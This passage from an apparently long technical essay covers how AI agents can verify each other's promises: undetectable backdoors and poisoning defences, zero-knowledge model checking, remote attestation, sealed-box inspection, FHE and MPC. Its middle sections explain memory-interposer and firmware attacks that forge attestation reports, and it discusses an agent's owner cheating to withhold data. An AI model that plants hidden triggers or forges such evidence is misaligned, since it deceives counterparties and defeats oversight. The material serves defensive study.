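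The theorem also limits certificates. In some backdoored networks, every input has a nearby input that receives a different answer, yet nobody can tell these networks apart from stable ones. An efficient certifier that reads the weights and never wrongly certifies a network as stable must reject these backdoored networks. It must also reject nearly all honest networks of the same kind, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. An honest trainer might still convince B by proving something that can't be checked from the weights, such as that the random numbers used in training came from a source the trainer did not control. This would require a proof of training, which takes a lot of computation.

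Later work has found cases where such backdoors can be removed or cannot arise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, by computing the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. If the correct function is linear, for example, then *f*(7) = *f*(27) − *f*(20), and any other random shift works as well as 20. The attacker cannot plant a trigger in questions that the user picks at random. The defence depends on the structure of the correct answers, and the answers to "should A share with B?" have no such structure. Whoever runs the model also has to apply the defence, and in the dataset game that is A.

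*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and obtain a program that also recognises the trigger. This means the attacker cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

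Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When the key made the trigger as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This reassures A if it worries that a stranger has tampered with its training data and can collect enough examples of the trigger. It does little for B, because A's owner is not limited to labels and can set the weights directly or choose the randomness used in training, the two routes that Kaneko identifies in existing cryptographic backdoors. Tests therefore cannot support a claim about A's private model if the owner is prepared to cheat, however many tests the model passes.

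### A hidden gate with a public rule

The gate avoids these difficulties because its behaviour does not depend on the private model. If G's code is entirely public, B can analyse it with ordinary tools and needs no zero-knowledge proof. But A may want to hide part of G, such as a list of firms it refuses to deal with or the steps it takes to check an offer. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that such a program obeys a public rule.

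*Model checking* is an established technique for proving that a system obeys a rule in every possible run. It represents the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. In Berrang and colleagues' version, the rule and a certificate of correctness are public, while a cryptographic commitment hides the system's starting states and moves.

Rules are written in a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The part of A's promise that B cares about is:

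always (valid evidence from B has arrived → eventually G releases the key).

The other half, that G releases nothing without evidence, protects A, which can check it in its own code.

The certificate is a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number. While a release is due, every move must lower the number. Because it cannot fall below zero, G cannot postpone the release forever. A simple gate might have these six states:

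| State of G | Rank while a release is due |
|---|---|
| No evidence from B yet | ∞ |
| Evidence in, three steps left | 3 |
| Evidence in, two steps left | 2 |
| Evidence in, one step left | 1 |
| Key released | 0 |
| Session closed without release | ∞ |

There are 36 possible moves between six states, counting moves from a state to itself. A and B can each use the public table to work out which 12 would break the rule. With three steps left, for instance, G may not stay where it is, close the session or forget the evidence. A encodes its hidden list of moves as a polynomial that equals 1 for moves G can make and 0 for the rest, commits to the polynomial, and proves that it equals 0 for all 12 forbidden moves. B learns nothing about which of the other 24 moves G can make.

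These checks restrict which moves G can make but do not require it to have any, so a hidden gate that got stuck once B's evidence arrived would pass. B therefore also needs proof that G has a next move in every state where a release is due.

Listing every possible move works only for small systems, because A's work grows with the square of the number of states. Berrang and colleagues' second scheme instead describes the system by commands, such as "if fewer than three attempts have failed and the clock is below 1,000, try again". The conditions and updates must be linear. A then has to prove that certain sets of inequalities have no solution, which it can do by multiplying each inequality by a non-negative number and adding the results to reach a contradiction. For example, *x* ≤ 3 and −*x* ≤ −5, each multiplied by 1, add up to 0 ≤ −2. The multipliers are the evidence, and A keeps them hidden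 while proving in zero knowledge that they work.

The table shows some of Berrang and colleagues' results on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The handshake is how two computers open a connection, and DHCP is the protocol a device uses to get a network address. In each case they proved that the system does not wait forever.

| System | States | Scheme | Preparation | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
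| Handshake | 32 | Lists moves | 0.2 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| DHCP client | about 3,600 | Lists moves | 34 min | 1 min | 38 s |
| DHCP client | about 3,600 | Commands | 47 s | 25 min | 3 min |
| DHCP client, longer waits | about 2 million | Commands | 47 s | 25 min | 3 min |
| Scheduler for four processes | about 300 | Lists moves | 1 min | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Scheduler for four processes | about 300 | Commands | 4 min | 68 min | 8 min |

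With commands, the amount of computation needed depends on how complicated the rules are and hardly at all on the number of states. Lengthening the DHCP client's waits multiplied the number of states by more than 500 without changing the times, but the small scheduler, whose logic is more complicated, took over an hour. With five processes, the prover ran out of memory.

Proving a rule about a gate like the one above, which has six states, would take a fraction of a second. If the gate also had a deadline of a million clock ticks, the command-based scheme would be the one to use. These schemes can't handle a language model. If its state is the text so far, 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already give about 10⁴⁷⁰ states, and no short list of linear commands describes how it moves between them.

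The six-state description also treats "valid evidence has arrived" as a yes-or-no event, but G has to check a signature, which involves nonlinear arithmetic on numbers hundreds of bits long. If the hidden part of G included this check, A could make it reject every signature from B, and the proof would still hold because a release would never become due. A should therefore publish the signature check and hide only the steps before it, such as deciding whom to deal with. Once G has publicly accepted an exchange with B, no private condition should be able to stop the release.

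The public parts can also reveal information about the hidden system. Here, B learns that G releases the key within three steps of receiving the evidence. Berrang and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, the rule and certificate fit only one possible system, which anyone could then reconstruct. They leave open how to choose rules and certificates that avoid this.

B still needs separate evidence that the machine guarding A's dataset runs a program matching the description of G that A committed to.

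## Proving which program is running with trusted hardware

A processor can supply this evidence through remote attestation, which produces a signed report in a fraction of a second. Proving a language model's output in zero knowledge takes minutes or hours. But remote attestation requires B to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

### From loading the program to releasing a secret

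Suppose A runs gate G on a server, and B will not release the key to its dataset until it knows G is running there.

The processor first sets aside memory for G. It blocks all other software from that memory, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one server), and encrypts the contents before they leave the chip. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which contains G, an operating system and whatever else G needs.

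While loading the protected software, the processor computes a hash of the code and settings. This measurement covers only the starting state, so TDX adds four registers for whatever the virtual machine loads later. Software can extend such a register but cannot set it freely. The new value is the hash of the old value joined to the hash of the new component. If the register starts at R₀ and the machine loads G and then a settings file S, it ends at

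H(H(R₀, H(G)), H(S)).

Loading the same files in a different order would produce a different value. SEV-SNP has no comparable registers, according to *Proof of Cloud*, so on AMD machines A has to include G in the image that the processor measures at launch.

G then requests a report containing these measurements. The report has a 64-byte field for data of G's choice, where G puts a hash of B's nonce, the session's public key and the hash of A's file. This prevents the replay and relay attacks described earlier.

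The signing key must come from the chip, because A could copy a key stored anywhere else. An AMD processor derives the key from the installed firmware version and a secret seed that AMD burned into the chip. On an Intel processor, an enclave written by Intel generates an attestation key and signs the report with it. A second Intel enclave certifies that key with another key, which depends on secrets of the individual processor, and Intel certifies the second key. With either manufacturer, B follows a chain of certificates back to a root certificate it already trusts, as a web browser does.

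B also needs to know which measurement to expect. B can compute it from G's published code if compiling the same code always gives the same bytes and B can get all the other software in the virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* notes that Microsoft Azure once placed a closed-source layer beneath its protected virtual machines, so customers could not reproduce the measurement.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the party that receives a report. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match a trusted reference value, and the nonce must be fresh. B should also reject firmware versions with known flaws. If any check fails, B sends nothing. Otherwise, B encrypts its secret with the session's public key, and only the program in the report should be able to read it.

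The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines common names for the parts of this procedure in its Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. The table applies these names to the dataset exchange as Sokolov describes it.

| RATS term | Meaning | In the dataset exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The protected part of A's server, running G |
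| Evidence | Signed measurements | The hardware report |
| Endorsements | A manufacturer's statements about a device and its keys | Certificates from Intel or AMD |
| Reference Values | The measurements to expect | The hash that B computed from G's code |
| Verifier | The party that checks the evidence | B, or a service that B trusts |
| Attestation Results | The outcome of the check | "Current firmware, running G" |
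| Relying Party | The party that acts on the outcome | B, deciding whether to share |

B can be both Verifier and Relying Party, or it can use an outside service as the Verifier. The service saves B from tracking certificates and firmware flaws, but a dishonest one could approve any program.

Passing the checks shows which code the machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, stresses that passing them does not show the code is correct. If G mishandles messages longer than 4,096 bytes, A could use such a message to take control of it. The launch measurement would stay the same, so B would still accept the report. The shorter G is, the easier it is for B to find such a flaw before relying on G.

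### When the verifier may not see the code

B can't learn what a program does from its measurement if B has never seen the program. If A attests its whole private agent, B receives a valid signature on a hash B doesn't recognize. B can compare hashes to tell whether A ran the same agent last week, but can't tell whether that agent shares or withholds.

The simplest solution is to measure only the public gate and let it load the private part afterwards as data. The wrapper in *Proof-of-Guardrail*, by Jin and colleagues, works this way. The enclave launches the wrapper *f* first, and the hardware records its measurement *m*. Only then does the developer load the private agent *s*. For each user message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent behind the public filter and produces a response

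*r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).

The wrapper then requests a signed document containing *m* and the hash of *x* and *r* together. The user compares *m* with the measurement of the published wrapper and recomputes the hash. Since the wrapper's code is public, the user knows the wrapper computed this hash from the real message and response, even though *s* remains secret.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in 100, and verification failed every time. They did not test attacks on the underlying platform.

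Running the agent and its filters in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than running them outside. For example, the average response time for one set of chat messages rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are approximate. Generating each signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, because the enclave had to keep its entire software environment in memory. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 instead of $8.

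Jin and colleagues' system protects the link between a response and the filter, but it is not designed to hide the conversation from the developer. Users also have to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave on an external service. The wrapper can check that it is connected to the genuine service, but users must decide for themselves whether to trust that service's answers.

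#### Running the private model on protected hardware

The measured overhead therefore doesn't include the model's own computation. If A's claim concerns which model produced an answer, the model must run on protected hardware too, and a large model needs a graphics processor. Some of Nvidia's graphics processors have a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports. The protected virtual machine encrypts the data it exchanges with the graphics processor, and this transfer is a major source of delay. A long answer needs a lot of computation per byte transferred, so the relative slowdown should be smaller than for a short job that moves a lot of data. B also has to check two reports and confirm that both devices belong to the same system.

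Companies already sell services of this kind. Bicakci describes Microsoft's confidential inference service, which publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives).

A's gate, G, can run on an ordinary protected processor while A's model runs elsewhere and sends it suggestions, so G doesn't need a confidential graphics processor. The model's computation then adds nothing to the overhead of attestation, and the model's weights never enter the machine that runs G.

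#### Certifying properties instead of hashes

Another approach is to attest a property of the software instead of its hash. In 2004, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, and separately a group at IBM, proposed this for ordinary computers. Hashes caused problems there because they changed with every software update, revealed exactly which programs a person used, and let a company refuse service to people who ran a competitor's software.

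In the basic scheme, a trusted third party examines a program and signs a certificate linking its hash to a property. For A, the certificate might state that the program with hash *h* always releases the dataset after receiving valid evidence that B has shared. B checks that *h* appears in both the certificate and the hardware report, without seeing the code. Later versions let a computer prove that its hash is on a certified list without revealing which hash it has.

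B must then rely on the examiner, and A must show the code to someone. As with B's list of accepted versions, each update needs a new entry, and mistaken entries must be revoked.

Also in 2004, Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed attesting a trusted virtual machine that would check the behaviour of the programs running inside it. The gate is a narrow version of their idea, since it checks one rule and controls one action.

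Newer systems compute the property inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues mention Laminator (2024) and PAL\*M (2026), which produce verifiable "property cards" for machine-learning models. The setup is like the wrapper's, except that *f* is a public test program, *s* is the private model and *r* is a result such as the model's accuracy. Attestable audits, a 2025 proposal, do the same with safety tests, and users can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed. This removes the need to trust the tester's computers or staff.

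These results are still test scores, so attestation rules out a false score but not a hidden trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can also be combined, since each can prove something the other doesn't. Berrang and colleagues' method proves that a hidden list of commands obeys a rule, but not that any machine follows the list. A could run a public interpreter in an enclave, load the hidden commands into it, and have the interpreter put a commitment to them in the hardware report. If A's zero-knowledge proof refers to the same commitment, B learns that the machine follows these commands and that they obey the rule. B doesn't need to see the code or trust an examiner, but does depend on the hardware as well as the proof system.

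### Attacks that make a false report look genuine

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that people with modest budgets can defeat these protections. Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its socket. Current server chips encrypt what they write to memory, but writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes.

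An attacker can exploit this repetition without decrypting anything. Suppose a program keeps a table of 16 known values and looks one up for every four bits of a secret number. An attacker who records the ciphertext of each value can recognise which one the program reads each time, and so learn the secret four bits at a time.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to recent Intel servers, using an interposer that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. On a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, the researchers extracted the key that the processor uses to certify attestation keys. With that key, they could sign reports for any program, on any computer, without running an enclave.

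A could write a report containing G's measurement, B's nonce and a session key that A controls. The signature would lead back to Intel's root certificate, so all of B's checks would pass. B would then send the key to its dataset, and A would read the data without ever having run G.

The forged reports also undermined Nvidia's protection. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own, and ran the workload unprotected. They also attacked the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps contracts confidential. Its validators all shared one master key. The researchers extracted a private key from a single node's enclave, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read everything. Copies of a gate should therefore have separate keys, so that opening one machine does not expose the others.

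De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, instead changed what the processor reads. Their interposer drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, this let them replace the recorded measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted program. The hardware then signed the false measurement with its genuine key, so keeping that key secret did not prevent the forgery.

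The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs to open the server once, briefly, and can do the rest in software. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode did not prevent the forged measurement, but it blocked another attack that switched someone else's virtual machine into debugging mode to read its memory.

Some attacks require no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The operator of an AMD server controls its startup firmware, which can leave part of the memory routing unlocked. The operator can then discard the data that the security processor writes while setting up its protections, yet the machine still indicates that the setup succeeded. This gave the researchers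 full access to protected memory and let them forge reports.

The table summarises these attacks and two earlier ones. SecurityWeek reported on WireTap, and Intel published a summary of WireTap and Battering RAM.

| Attack | Access needed | What researchers obtained | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, with parts under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
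| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Ability to read and write SGX memory | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode on newer chips can help |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, with parts under $1,000 | Intel's certified signing key, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the server's startup firmware | Access to AMD's protected memory, and forged reports | AMD: firmware updates |
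| DDRop (2026) | One brief physical visit, plus control of the server's software | Forged reports on Intel TDX, with more limited effects on AMD | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

Intel and AMD have consistently treated physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attack does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a similar response from both companies to DDRop.

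A quick fix is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for better hardware was not realistic as of 2026.

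Software flaws are easier to repair, and B can require a firmware version that includes the repair. This requirement fails if the attacker has the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting that seed from AMD's Milan server processors through software alone. Because the keys for different firmware versions all come from the same seed, an attacker who has it can sign reports as if the machine had the latest update. B should then refuse all reports from the affected chips.

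### When the prover owns the machine

Intel and AMD designed these protections for customers who rent a virtual machine and want to keep its contents from the cloud provider's software. The protections assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. But if A owns the server that runs G, A has physical access to it, and A is the party B needs protection from. The reports are identical in both cases, so B can't tell from a report whether A has physical access to the server.

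Intel advises parties that rely on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. For B, this means asking who holds the machine, which also determines which agent is at risk.

| Who holds the machine that runs G | Who could open it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A forges a report, takes B's data and withholds its own |
| B | B | B reads A's dataset, and any private model on the machine, without sharing |
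| A cloud provider that both accept | The provider's staff, or someone who bribes them | Either agent could lose its secrets |

If A holds the machine, B has to estimate whether an attack would be worth it to A. Suppose 70% of the owners B deals with run a genuine gate, and the other 30% would withhold if they could get away with it. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in parts and skilled work, and withholding gains the owner $100 per exchange. One exchange would not cover the cost of the attack, but the owner could reuse the extracted key until the manufacturer revoked it, and would recover the cost if the key lasted for 50 exchanges.

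If a single exchange offers a gain of $100,000, all the dishonest owners have reason to attack, and a successful check leaves B's confidence unchanged at 70%. That is enough for the original dataset game, where the threshold is one third, but too low for the version where B risks losing 10 and needs about 83%. Attestation adds most to B's confidence when cheating pays less than an attack costs.

#### Showing where the machine is

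A can reduce this risk by running G at a cloud provider, because the provider's staff control the building and A cannot insert an interposer. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider has little reason to attack its own machines, since the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. But A has to show B that G runs there, and the standard report identifies the processor but not the building it is in.

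*Proof of Cloud* uses a second chip, a Trusted Platform Module, which the provider certifies. This chip, or a virtual version of it, signs its own record of the software that started, and the verifier checks that this record matches the measurements in the processor's report. If the link to the provider fails, B still has the ordinary attestation. Sakurai cites signing times of about 300 milliseconds for the virtual version and 550 for the physical chip.

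Sakurai's TEE Anchor avoids the second chip. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation records the identifier of each machine in its buildings and signs a certificate for it. B checks the hardware report as usual, then checks that the identifier matches one of these certificates. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. If the organisation sells a machine, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

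Checking the server's identifier against the provider's list also defeats most reports forged with a stolen key. A might extract the signing key from its own server, but Intel's certificate ties that key to the server's identifier, which is not on the list. The same check protects against DDRop, which forges the measurement.

Other systems require trust in different parties. AMD can issue a signing key to a registered cloud provider, so the signature itself identifies the provider, but Sakurai reads AMD's documents as restricting this to cloud companies. Intel lets anyone who owns Intel machines certify them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register that links processors to locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote, along with physical witnesses or other evidence.

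A certificate from the owner helps only if B trusts the owner. If A certifies that its own server is in A's building, B learns that A can open the server. B should itself choose which providers to accept and make sure that A does not control them.

Location evidence also helps with a weakness in encrypted connections to enclaves. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. His team tested seven ways of tying a hardware report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. Including a session key in the report, as G does, is therefore not a complete defence.

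Sakurai argues that such an attack on well-designed connections needs a private key from the enclave or the processor, and that getting one requires physical access if the software has no flaws. A proof that the machine is in a guarded building would then prevent this attack too. But the argument assumes flawless software, and Fabricked and the attack on Milan processors show that this assumption can fail.

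Guarding a building does not stop every attacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with access to the servers, tampering during delivery, and authorities who compel a provider to grant access. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and leaves the organisation to guard against them. If little is at stake in an exchange, B might reasonably accept G's report from a large provider, because A would have to corrupt someone there to cheat. If the same report came from a server in A's office, B could conclude little more than that A either runs G or found it worthwhile to forge the evidence.

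## Private inspection that releases only a verdict

A hardware report helps B only if B knows what the reported program does. If A keeps that program private, someone or something else has to read it on B's behalf. The ideal *inspector* reads the private code of both agents, tells each whether the other will keep its promise, and retains nothing else. Goethe's lawyer had a similar job and failed because nothing stopped him from talking. A program can be a better inspector because its designers can limit its output and erase its memory afterwards.

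The gate handles any promise that fits into a short public rule, but B needs an inspector for questions about the parts A won't publish. For example, B may want to know whether the file behind gate G contains the customer records A described, or whether A's agent deletes B's data after using it.

### Sealed boxes

An early version appears in *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated human minds. Hanson calls it a "spur safe", after the book's word for a copy that does one short task and then ends. A and B each place a copy of themselves in a sealed computer. The copies read each other's code, perhaps for hours, and discuss a proposed contract. Each copy can then send its original one of three messages: enter the contract, don't enter it, or maybe. The safe deletes everything else.

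A choice among three messages carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so A's copy cannot leak B's code. The safe should send the messages at a fixed time, because a copy could otherwise encode information in the delay. Each agent's copy examines the other by that agent's own standards, so neither has to rely on anyone else's judgement. A buyer could use the same arrangement to examine an invention before paying for it.

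Both agents still have to trust the safe. Each original must verify that the message came from its own copy, but if the copy signs with the agent's private key, whoever runs the safe could steal that key. In an enclave, the copy can instead generate a new key, which the hardware report can tie to the safe's code. Both copies are still in one machine's memory, so an attacker who breaks the hardware's protections gets the code and weights of both agents.

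*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a box that also enforces conditions on what the copies may reveal. The paper studies players with private information who might gain by disclosing it, but only to a counterpart that will not misuse it. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and one has a stronger army than its rival believes. That country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point.

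Suppose the rival gains 3 from a surprise attack on the right site and loses 5 from an attack on the wrong one. Attacking a randomly chosen site loses 1 on average, so the rival won't attack without inspecting. An inspection would show it the right site, and it would then attack and gain 3. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and the two may fight a war that both would have avoided if they had known each other's strength.

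DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that discloses the player's information only if the counterpart's device will keep to the agreement. They prove that players with such devices can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, where nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. To build the devices, they suggest that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the moves and information that each agent's device permits. If a copy tries to send out something the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside.

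The box makes no strategic decisions, so the agents do not need a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current AI systems lack the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. They mention secure multiparty computation as a possible way to build it.

### Checking code without being able to read it

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) could replace the sealed box, because it lets B run a program on A's code while the code stays encrypted.

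A simple scheme for single bits shows how this is possible. A keeps an odd number secret, say 101. To encrypt a bit, A adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. A might encrypt 1 as 1 + 4 + 7 × 101 = 712, and another 1 as 1 + 6 + 5 × 101 = 512. To decrypt, A divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. For 712 the remainder is 5, so the bit is 1.

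B can compute with these numbers without knowing 101:

| B's operation on 712 and 512 | Result | Remainder A finds | Decrypted bit | Logical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1,224 | 12 | 0 | Exactly one of the bits is 1 |
| Multiply | 364,544 | 35 | 1 | Both bits are 1 |

These two operations, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any program that runs for a fixed number of steps. But the remainders grow with each operation. Here, adding 5 and 7 gave 12, and multiplying them gave 35. Once a remainder passes 101, decryption can give the wrong bit. Secure schemes use far larger numbers and periodically refresh the encrypted values, a slow step called *bootstrapping*.

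With FHE, B can inspect A's code in three messages.

| Message | What it contains | What the recipient can read |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A's code, encrypted with A's key | Nothing |
| B to A | The result of B's check and B's signature on it, both still encrypted with A's key | The verdict and the signature |
| A to B | The same verdict and signature, decrypted | The verdict and the signature |

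While the data stay encrypted, B's program checks whether A's code has the property B cares about, such as sharing whenever B shares, and signs the verdict (0 or 1) with B's secret signing key. A must decrypt the reply, but cannot change a 0 to a 1 because it cannot forge B's signature. Before passing the reply on, A confirms that it contains only a one-bit verdict and a signature, and not, for example, part of A's source code.

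B's program should sign a fresh nonce along with the verdict and check that the encrypted code matches A's published commitment. A should insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, since B could otherwise encode parts of A's code in its choice of signature. B also has to randomise its reply, because A knows the original remainders, 5 and 7, and would know from a remainder of 35 that B multiplied those two bits.

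#### B can ask a different question

A can check that the reply contains only one bit, but can't check which question B asked. B could promise to test whether A shares and instead test whether A gives in to a threatened loss of 50, and A would decrypt the answer and hand it over. B can learn any one bit about A's code in each session, so repeated sessions would let B run the binary search described earlier.

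B cannot learn more than this by running extra checks in private, because the results stay encrypted. B also cannot recognise a result by comparing it with a known encryption of 1, because the same bit has many encryptions. In the example, both 712 and 512 are encryptions of 1.

A and B could agree on a public check V in advance. B would then have to show that it ran only V. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof that its reply follows from applying V and its hidden signing key to A's message. This would be extremely slow, because B would have to prove every step of a computation that is already slow under encryption.

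Once V is public, a simpler method is for A to run V on its own code and prove in zero knowledge that the code behind its commitment passes. B never handles A's code in any form and cannot replace V with a different test.

FHE is still useful if B wants to hide the check so that A cannot write code tailored to pass it. But then A cannot tell whether the hidden check is a test or a question about A's reservation price. An independent reviewer could read B's check, confirm that it tests only the agreed property, and sign its hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) handles a similar problem with an enclave. The model's owner and auditor load their secrets into the same enclave, which keeps the weights private and hides the test data so that the owner cannot prepare for it. The output identifies an approved version of the audit code.

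### Computing on shares

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), agents A and B together run a function they have both agreed on, so neither can secretly replace it. Suppose A can spend 40 and B can spend 35 on a joint purchase, and they want to find the total without announcing either figure.

A and B do all arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers wrap around after 100. A splits 40 into two random *shares*, 17 and 23, keeps 17 and sends 23 to B. B splits 35 into 90 and 46, which add up to 136, or 35 modulo 101. It sends 90 to A and keeps 46.

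| | Share of 40 | Share of 35 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 17 | 90 | 107, which wraps to 6 |
| B holds | 23 | 46 | 69 |

Each party adds the shares it holds, and the two then exchange their sums to get the total, 6 + 69 = 75. Before this exchange, B could learn nothing from the 23 it received, because any budget from 0 to 100 could have produced that share with a suitable other share.

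If two agents use secure multi-party computation (MPC) to add their budgets and the total is 75, agent A can subtract its own budget of 40 and learn that B's is 35. MPC doesn't hide what an agent can work out from the result and its own input. To decide on a joint purchase that costs 70, the agents should compute only whether their total is at least 70. If it is, A learns only that B's budget is at least 30.

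#### Multiplication and comparison

The parties can add shared numbers locally, but they must communicate to multiply them, because the product includes terms that combine one party's shares with the other's. The usual method uses a *multiplication triple*, made up of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The parties hold shares of all three, but neither knows the values. A helper or a separate protocol prepares the triple beforehand.

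To multiply *x* = 40 by *y* = 35, suppose the triple is *a* = 12, *b* = 20 and *c* = 240, which wraps to 38. The parties reveal *x* − *a* = 28 and *y* − *b* = 15. These numbers disclose nothing about *x* and *y*, because *a* and *b* are random and hidden. The product is

*xy* = *c* + 28*b* + 15*a* + 28 × 15 = 38 + 560 + 180 + 420 = 1,198,

which wraps to 87, and so does 40 × 35 = 1,400. The only secrets in this formula are *a*, *b* and *c*, and each is multiplied by a public number at most, so each party can compute its share of the answer alone. Every multiplication uses up a triple, and the parties exchange messages to reveal the two differences.

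To compare two numbers, the parties work on shares of each number's bits. They go from the lowest bit to the highest, keeping a shared running answer to "is the first number larger?" Where the bits differ, the answer becomes yes if the first number has the 1 and no if the second does. Where they match, it stays the same. Each update takes one secret multiplication, so comparing two 32-bit prices takes 32 multiplications. In the budget example, the parties would also have to convert their shares of the total into shares of its bits, which takes further multiplications.

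For small functions, the parties can use a *garbled circuit* instead. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its answer as a list of bits, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and a circuit counts the positions where both have a 1. The first company replaces each bit's possible values with random labels and encrypts the truth table of each logic gate. The second company gets the labels for its own bits through a protocol called *oblivious transfer*, which keeps those bits hidden from the first company. With one label for each input, it can decrypt only one row of each table as it works through the circuit to the final count.

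In a standard construction, each AND gate on two secret bits requires 32 bytes of communication, so comparing two 32-bit prices takes about a kilobyte. Checking that an input of up to 55 bytes matches a SHA-256 hash takes roughly 22,600 AND gates, or about 0.7 megabytes. Proving that an input is genuine can therefore require much more communication than the comparison, but both are practical.

The protocols above also assume that both parties follow the rules. In the budget example, B could report its sum as 79 instead of 69, and A would compute a total of 85 without noticing. Because A and B each have reason to cheat, they need a stronger protocol that attaches a secret check value to each share, so that a false share almost always fails the check. This requires more computation and communication.

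### What private inference costs

If the inspector is a language model, an MPC protocol has to perform billions of multiplications on shares, along with comparisons and other functions that multiplication cannot express. PUMA, a 2023 system, was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, reports that PUMA takes about 5 minutes to generate each token with three parties that all follow the protocol. According to the survey, most tests only go up to models the size of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

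Newer work has made MPC faster, but mostly on small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs BERT-large on 128 tokens with two servers, each with its own graphics processor. Its waiting time is about 26% shorter than that of an earlier system, Sigma, not counting the preparation that generates cryptographic keys for each run. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested much smaller neural networks using CrypTen, the MPC software that DiGiovanni and Clifton cite as a possible basis for their box. With two parties, the smallest model took about a tenth of a second, excluding network delays.

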